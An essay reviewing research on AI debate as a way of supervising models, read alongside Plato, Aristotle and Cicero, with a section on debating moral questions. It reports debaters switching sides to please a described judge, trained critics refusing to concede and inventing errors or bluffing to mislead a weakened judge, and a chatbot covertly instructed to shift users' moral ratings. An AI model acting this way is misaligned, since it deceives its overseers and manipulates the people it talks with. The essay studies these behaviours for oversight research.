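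A model may argue badly for an answer that it would normally reject. In their experiment on unfamiliar technology, Carro and colleagues worried that debaters trained to be truthful would drift towards the same position in different words, so they made each debater stick to a general line, such as that supersonic airliners had never existed. Elasky and colleagues make a related criticism in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, that assigning sides can make consultancy look artificially weak. They think "open consultancy", in which the consultant chooses its own answer, is a cleaner comparison.

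*Confirmation bias* (2025) also uses open consultancy and mentions a proposal to measure how strongly a supervision method rewards telling the truth over deceiving. That measure is closer to what a developer needs to know than the judge's accuracy alone.

Assigning a debater its side tests for a different danger than letting it choose. A debater assigned a false answer stands in for a system that knows it is wrong and lies. A debater that chooses its side defends the answer it would give anyway, so when it argues for a false answer, it has made a mistake. Both could happen in practice, and a judge who can catch a debater arguing against its own belief may still be misled by one that is confident in a false answer.

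Kenton, Siegel and colleagues tested the second danger on nine sets of questions, with AI models as judges. A lone consultant defending its own choice was about equally convincing whether that choice was right or wrong. In "open debate", one debater defended the answer it would have given anyway and the other had to oppose it. Judges accepted right choices slightly less often than with the lone consultant, but were much better at rejecting wrong ones.

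This result supports Cicero's view. The opponent was normally a copy of the same model, so when the first debater chose a wrong answer, the opponent was probably arguing for a correct answer that it would not have chosen itself. It still helped the judge see the mistake.

### Debaters who argue against their own beliefs

In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) point out that a debater who defends a false answer is lying only if it believes the answer is false. If it is sincerely mistaken, it might argue as well as an opponent who is right. They therefore tested whether debaters argue better for what they believe.

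The researchers started with 300 questions, mostly moral dilemmas, with no agreed answers. One asked whether a scientist should continue a project that the military would probably use for mass destruction. They put each question to four models several times, in different wordings, and counted a model's consistent answer as its belief. They dropped every question on which any model was inconsistent, leaving 145. They acknowledge that this is a thin notion of belief, but it at least shows what a model says when it hasn't been asked to win a debate.

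Next, they described to each model a judge who was likely to disagree with its belief, and asked it to choose which side to defend. For example, a model that put duty above revenge might face a vindictive judge who approved of vigilantes. The models often switched to the side the judge would like, but rarely switched when the researchers did not describe the judge.

Plato wanted speakers to study their listeners to fit the speech to the soul. These models also used what they knew about the listener to choose which side to argue. A developer who lets debaters choose their sides therefore cannot assume they will choose what they believe. Withholding information about the judge might help at first, but the debaters would learn the judge's preferences from the verdicts during training.

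The descriptions affected only the debaters. The actual judge was another AI model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, instructed to be objective. It read three turns from each side. All four models won more often when they argued for what they believed, in consultancy as well as in debate. This included the most persuasive model, OpenAI's o3, so greater skill had not removed the difference.

Carro and colleagues take this as support for the idea that lying is harder than refuting a lie, but the AI judge's own preferences could also explain it. Almost any chatbot would give the same answer to some of the dilemmas, such as whether a judge should take a bribe. On those questions, the side a debater believed was probably also the side the AI judge preferred from the start. The AI judge did tend to favour the same side of a question whoever argued for it. When both debaters wrote at the same time, on average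 84.5% of its verdicts on a question favoured the same side.

A better test would use questions on which two debaters disagree and have each argue the same side against the same opponents. If the one that believed that side did better, after allowing for general skill, its belief would be the likely reason.

The ratings of argument quality showed the opposite pattern. The researchers gave GPT-5 pairs of arguments by the same model on the same question, one for the model's belief and one against, without saying which was which. GPT-5 tended to find the arguments *against* the model's belief clearer, more relevant and better supported by evidence. Carro and colleagues suggest that lying takes more effort and so produces more elaborate arguments, as it can in people, though they are unsure whether this applies to AI. The unpopular side may also have needed more argument. For example, defending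 judges who take bribes requires more evidence and explanation than condemning them.

If believing its case makes a debater more persuasive, belief helps the true side only when the debaters' beliefs are true. If both debaters shared a mistaken belief, the debater arguing the false side would have the advantage. A developer would then have reason to worry about what the debaters believe, even if the debaters never lied.

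### When the reward contradicts the instructions

In a 2026 experiment by Kenton and colleagues, critics trained with the same reward behaved the same way whether or not they had been told to be honest. The "Honest Broker" instruction told the critic to confirm correct solutions and criticise only flaws that mattered. The other instruction told it to present the strongest evidence against every solution.

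The researchers also told some debaters to mislead. The table shows how each instruction fared.

| Debater and instruction | Behaviour late in training |
|---|---|
| Critic told to be an honest broker | Rarely conceded, and quibbled over wording |
| Critic told to attack every solution | The same |
| Solver told to give wrong answers | Tried to solve the problems correctly |
| Critic told to lead a weakened judge to the wrong verdict | Invented errors and bluffed |

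Early on, the solver sometimes revealed its instruction with remarks like "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". It then learned to ignore the instruction because correct answers brought more reward. The honest critic also stopped following its instruction, because it lost votes when it conceded. The misleading critic had no reason to change, because its bluffs persuaded the weakened judge. Even so, the solver facing it became about as accurate as one facing an ordinary critic.

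The contest, then, seems to matter more than the debater's starting intentions when those intentions come from instructions. Kenton and colleagues call this a mild test, however. They put the dishonesty only in the instructions, and a habit of deceiving learned in earlier training could be much harder to remove.

### Can developers train honesty separately?

Penalties curbed the Old Bailey prosecutors' improper tactics better than instructions did. But penalties work only if a checker can recognise dishonesty, and a debater would still gain from any trick the checker missed.

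Developers could also reward the debater separately for its private judgment and its public argument. Before the debate, it would state privately which answer it thinks is right, and developers would reward it for accuracy on questions with an answer key. It would then argue its assigned side and be rewarded for winning. Training the private judgment seems feasible where a key exists, since the DeepMind critic learned something similar. None of the experiments described so far combined the two rewards.

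Such a debater would resemble Cicero's advocate, who can defend a doubtful client in court and still tell a friend what he thinks. The arrangement would be useful only if the habits of debate did not spread to the private answers, which would have to stay honest even on questions without an answer key. The Old Bailey prosecutors, whose inventions spread to other tasks, give some reason for doubt. A developer could check for this by testing the private answers before and after debate training, on questions with known answers that the model had not seen. If the answers became less accurate, or moved towards whatever the judge preferred, the habits of debate would have spread to them.

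## Debating questions of right and wrong

Disputed moral questions have no agreed answers. Kenton and colleagues, who tested debate training on mathematics, warn that tasks involving value judgments "may behave differently". With no objective truth to check against, an AI judge may find it much harder to tell sound reasoning from flattery. But Kenton and colleagues also count value judgments among the tasks where supervisors most need a method like debate.

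### Measurement and disagreement

Plato explains in the *Euthyphro* (7b–d, Perseus translation) why moral disputes are harder to end than others. Euthyphro is prosecuting his father over the death of a servant who had killed a man. The father tied the servant up and sent someone to ask the religious advisers what to do, but the servant died before the answer came. Socrates says that he and Euthyphro could settle a disagreement about numbers by doing arithmetic, one about size by measuring, and one about weight by weighing. He says the disputes that turn people into enemies are about right and wrong, noble and disgraceful, good and bad.

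Socrates himself then narrows the gap between moral and factual disputes (8b–e). He says that nobody in court admits doing wrong and then argues that wrongdoers should go unpunished. Litigants argue about who did wrong, what he did and when. Much of this is factual, and a debate might help a judge with it. Euthyphro and his father could argue about whether the father knew that the servant might die. But even if they agreed on every fact, they could still disagree about whether the death was murder.

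In the *Phaedrus* (263a–b), Plato adds that moral words make deception easier. Everybody understands the same thing by "iron" or "silver", but people disagree about "justice" and "goodness", both with each other and with themselves. Phaedrus agrees that rhetoric has more power over such disputed words. Once the OpenAI debater had to choose one sense of "the iceberg", physics could settle the question. A debater can easily choose between two senses of "murder" too, but the judge still has to decide which sense matters.

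Socrates imagines a solution in the *Protagoras* (356c–357b). Things look bigger when they are close, and in the same way a pleasure today can seem to outweigh a greater pain next year. If our lives depended on choosing large things over small ones, an art of measurement would save us from being misled by appearances. Socrates argues that since our lives depend on choosing between pleasures and pains, we need an art of weighing those.

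The art of measurement that Socrates describes in the *Protagoras* would settle moral disputes only if pleasure were the only good thing and pain the only bad thing. The sophists in that dialogue accept that view of good and bad, but Socrates argues against it in the *Gorgias*. In the *Protagoras* he also puts off saying what kind of art it would be.

A modern method of scoring moral arguments has the same limitation. *Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains* (2026) describes a debate system in which an AI adjudicator gives each argument an ethics score from 0 ("ethically untenable") to 1 (exemplary). The adjudicator scores arguments against an ethical framework that someone chose beforehand, so anyone who doubts that framework learns little from the scores, however carefully the adjudicator applies it.

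### What would it mean for the better argument to win?

Without an answer key, researchers often measure persuasion instead of accuracy. Carro and colleagues did this when they counted wins in debates about moral dilemmas.

People do change their minds about such dilemmas. *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026) tested this with two versions of the trolley problem. In one, a person can flip a switch so that a runaway trolley kills one person instead of several. In the other, a person has to push someone off a footbridge to stop the trolley. After AI-generated counterarguments, 32% of participants reversed their judgment about the switch and 37% reversed theirs about the footbridge.

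These figures show that the arguments were effective, but not that they were good. For example, in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), people rated an immoral event from 1 to 9, then discussed it with a chatbot that presented itself as neutral. The chatbot had hidden instructions to raise ratings that started below 5 and lower those that started above 5, so it could push two people in opposite directions on the same question.

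Later in the *Euthyphro* (10a), Socrates asks whether the gods love what is holy because it is holy, or whether it is holy because they love it. A similar question applies to the judge of a moral debate. If an answer is right because the judge approves of it, no debater can mislead the judge, and a flatterer who wins has given the right answer by definition. If the judge is supposed to approve of an answer because it is right, the judge can make mistakes, and a developer needs a way to detect them other than the verdict.

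Socrates and Aristotle both looked for that sign among beliefs that people already hold. Socrates used the beliefs of the person he was questioning, and Aristotle used those of people in general.

### How Socrates refuted Polus

The elenchus is Socrates' method of refutation, which he also used on Ion: he shows that a person's own claims conflict. In the *Gorgias* (474c–475e), Polus says that suffering wrong is worse than doing it, although he admits that doing it is fouler, meaning more shameful. Socrates tells him that he and everyone else really believe the opposite, and argues for this as follows:

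1. People call bodies, sounds and laws fine because these things are pleasant, beneficial or both.
2. Things must therefore be foul because they are painful, bad or both.
3. Doing wrong is fouler than suffering it, so it must be more painful, worse or both.
4. Wrongdoers do not feel more pain than their victims.
5. Doing wrong must therefore be worse than suffering it.

When Socrates asks whether anyone would choose the worse and fouler thing, Polus answers, "I think not, by this argument at least". He is right to be cautious. Socrates had said that fine bodies please the people who look at them. By the same reasoning, a crime could be foul because it is painful to witness, but Socrates asks only about the criminal's pain. The conclusion also doesn't specify whom the crime is worse for. Polus could have said that a tyrant's crimes are worse for the city but better for the tyrant.

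Nobody raised these objections for Polus. In an AI debate, an opponent could raise them, so a judge might learn more from the same argument than Polus did.

### Which belief is false?

Even a flawless version of the argument would have a limit, which the scholar Gregory Vlastos called "the problem of the elenchus". Socrates often treats a contradiction as proof that the original claim was false. But the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Socratic elenchus or refutation* points out that a contradiction shows only that at least one of the person's statements is false. This matters so much for Socrates because he derives the contradiction from the original claim together with others he has asked the person to accept, as Potter explains in *The Elenchus and Ineradicable Truth*.

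Callicles thinks Polus made a mistake in admitting that doing wrong is fouler than suffering it, and that he admitted it because he was ashamed to say what he thought (482d–483a). Callicles says that suffering wrong is by nature both fouler and worse, and that doing wrong is fouler only by convention. He can therefore keep the claim that Socrates had refuted, without contradicting himself.

Vlastos's own solution was that Socrates must have assumed that everyone who holds a false moral belief also holds true beliefs that contradict it, which a questioner can always find and use to refute it. On that assumption, Socrates could reasonably think his own beliefs were true, because they had survived years of testing. This fits his remark that Polus already agreed with him without knowing it. It also fits what he later tells Callicles, that he does not know how these things are but has never met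 anyone who could deny his view without looking ridiculous (509a).

The philosopher Donald Davidson took up this idea in *Plato's Philosopher*, published in the London Review of Books. He thought that enough of people's beliefs are true that anyone who removes the contradictions among their own will end up mostly right on large matters. This closely resembles Aristotle's trust in people's instinct for the truth, and it is just as hard to check for moral beliefs.

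Hugh Benson gives a more modest answer. According to Wolfsdorf's survey *Socratic philosophizing* (2020), he thinks Socrates' immediate aim is to refute people's claims to moral *knowledge*. A contradiction is enough for that, because someone who contradicts himself about justice evidently does not know what it is. Other scholars doubt that the problem matters much to Plato. The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Does Socrates Have a Method?* describes a study by Harold Tarrant showing that Plato seldom uses words such as *elenchos*, and another by Hayden Ausland that finds many of Socrates' techniques in Athenian courtroom speeches.

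Benson's answer is the most useful for a judge, because it doesn't assume which moral beliefs are true. If a debater shows that a judge's beliefs about a case conflict, the judge learns that he or she is not yet in a position to decide it. A developer could then discard the judge's verdict on that case instead of training on it.

The elenchus can also sometimes justify changing a verdict. Imagine an Athenian who has voted to kill the men of Mytilene, but believes that nobody should die for what others did and that the common people took no part in the revolt. He has to give up either his vote or one of these beliefs. If he is much surer of the beliefs, he ought to change his vote. If he is less sure that the common people took no part, he has found a factual question that further debate might help to answer. But he could also decide that killing people for what others did is acceptable, which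 would make his beliefs consistent but much worse.

A debater who knows the judge's beliefs will bring up the ones that help its side. The judge is therefore safer if the opponent can do the same, since most positions on a difficult moral question conflict with something the judge believes. After hearing both, the judge would at least know which beliefs each verdict would mean giving up.

### Reputable opinions

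Aristotle starts from a wider set of beliefs. In the *Nicomachean Ethics* (1145b2–7), he says that we should set out how things seem, go through the difficulties, and then try to show that all the reputable opinions on the subject are true or, if that is impossible, most of them and the most authoritative. He considers the matter sufficiently proved if the difficulties are solved and the reputable opinions still stand.

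Aristotle uses the method on a claim that Socrates makes in the *Protagoras*. Most people think that someone can know an action is wrong and do it anyway because pleasure overcomes them. Socrates says that this is really ignorance, a failure to measure the pleasures and pains correctly. Aristotle objects that this plainly contradicts how things seem, but he suggests that people who give in to temptation have the knowledge without fully using it, like a drunk who can recite the verses of the philosopher Empedocles. If so, most people are right that such a person knows better, and Socrates is right that pleasure does not overcome knowledge in full use.

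A judge in an ordinary AI debate would have had to choose between Socrates and most people, and would have missed this solution. A judge who followed Aristotle would ask which answer preserves more of what people reasonably believe, and what must be given up to accept it. Aristotle also recommends explaining why the false view looked true, because this makes the true one more convincing (1154a22–26). A debater who did this would help the judge more than one who only listed the opponent's mistakes.

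This method can rightly overturn a judge's view when that view is eccentric. If a judge thinks that revenge justifies almost anything, that opinion conflicts with many others that people have good reasons to hold. The method is much less likely to correct a mistake that nearly every respectable person shares.

Slavery is the obvious example. Aristotle reports in the *Politics* that some people thought it unjust because it rested on force. They were right, but few people of standing agreed with them. Aristotle discussed their arguments and still concluded that some people are slaves by nature.

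An elenchus might have worked better here. Aristotle also recommends offering slaves their freedom as a reward (1330a), and Socrates could have asked him why freedom would be a good reward for people whom nature had made unfit for it. Aristotle might still have responded by dropping that recommendation and continuing to defend slavery.

An AI judge is trained on far more opinions than Aristotle had read, so it may be less likely to overlook a minority view. But its training also influences which opinions it treats as reputable.

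### When AI systems discuss moral questions

The experiments so far have mostly measured agreement or changes of opinion. Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025), in *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, used 1,000 of the most divisive posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. Two or three AI models discussed each post for up to four rounds, with no judge. The models' instructions made finding "the correct verdict" the top priority, but nobody knew which verdicts were correct. The researchers measured how often the models agreed, how often they changed their verdicts, and whether they appealed to the same values, such as honesty or personal autonomy.

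When both models answered at the same time, GPT-4.1 changed its first verdict in only 3.1% of its debates with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, while Claude changed its own in 28.2%. When they took turns, GPT-4.1 was the one that followed. Nearly 90% of debates ended in agreement within one round if Claude spoke first, compared with about 40% if GPT-4.1 did. The models also cited more of the same values once they agreed. That overlap could come from persuasion or from simple copying, since a model that copied a verdict would probably copy some of the reasons too.

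*Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on classic moral dilemmas. Two or three copies of the same model discussed the dilemmas for six rounds and rated the proposed action from 1 (unacceptable) to 7 (acceptable). When the action meant directly harming one person to help more people, groups accepted it more readily than a single model did, with about 1.8 times the odds of a higher rating. For less direct harm, such as flipping a switch, discussion made no clear difference.

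Human groups shift in the same direction as the models, apparently because discussion makes people more sensitive to consequences. The models instead seemed either to give moral rules less weight or to become more impartial between strangers and friends. Keshmirian and colleagues find the shift concerning, while a utilitarian might call it progress. We can't tell from the ratings which view is right, because they record only the direction of the shift.

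### Consistency without an answer key

Researchers can still catch some mistakes by checking whether a model's moral verdicts are consistent with each other. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) proposes tests that do not depend on any particular moral theory. For example, a model that refuses to help with a small deception should not agree to a larger one that is otherwise the same. The tests covered nine leading models in three simulated situations. Changing only the setting that controls how random a model's answers are could change its violation rate by up to 48 percentage points. *Incoherent by Design?* (2026) examines whether a model that has adopted one moral framework applies it consistently, leaving aside which framework is right.

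A change of mind should also carry over to related questions. Carro and colleagues tested this with scientific and technological claims by having some judges read a debate about one claim and then asking them about a different one. Their accuracy rose from 50.6% before the debate to 58.4% after it, an increase that chance could explain. For moral questions, the same design could test whether a judge had accepted a principle or only a verdict, but not whether the principle was right.

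These tests work like an elenchus, so they have Vlastos's problem too. Failing one means the model has made a mistake somewhere, but a model that is consistently wrong can still pass.

An experiment at Google DeepMind shows that this can happen. De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, took 156 dilemmas from four classic novels and used a logic program to check that nobody could fulfil both conflicting duties. A small model wrote eight answers to each dilemma, arguing from an assigned viewpoint such as utilitarianism. It then compared its own answers in pairs, and the training rewarded those it ranked as better argued. The model's rankings were a reasonable stand-in for human opinion. Before training, when it compared arguments written by people and gave a clear preference, its choice matched the human raters' choice 78.5% of the time.

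| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Changed its verdict on an ambiguous dilemma when the options swapped places | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Sided with whoever was telling the story | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Accepted the user's framing of a problem | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Chose the correct moral of a fable from five options | 56.5% | 53.4% |

The trained model hedged less and used words like "must" and "should" more often. Its verdicts were more stable, but its moral judgment did not improve. It still tended to side with the narrator when the same conflict was retold from the other side, so it often judged both people to be in the right.

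Of these tests, only the fables have an answer key, and a model could fail them by misunderstanding the story. The experiment also used a single small model, and nobody argued against its answers. An opponent might have questioned the user's framing, which the model's training to produce confident verdicts did little to encourage.

De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues made the verdicts even more stable without training, by showing the original model four worked examples. The model then changed its verdict in only 2.1% of the swapped dilemmas and sided with the narrator much less often, but it accepted the user's framing in 29.0% of posts. A developer who tested only whether verdicts stayed the same when the order changed would have chosen this version as the best moral judge.
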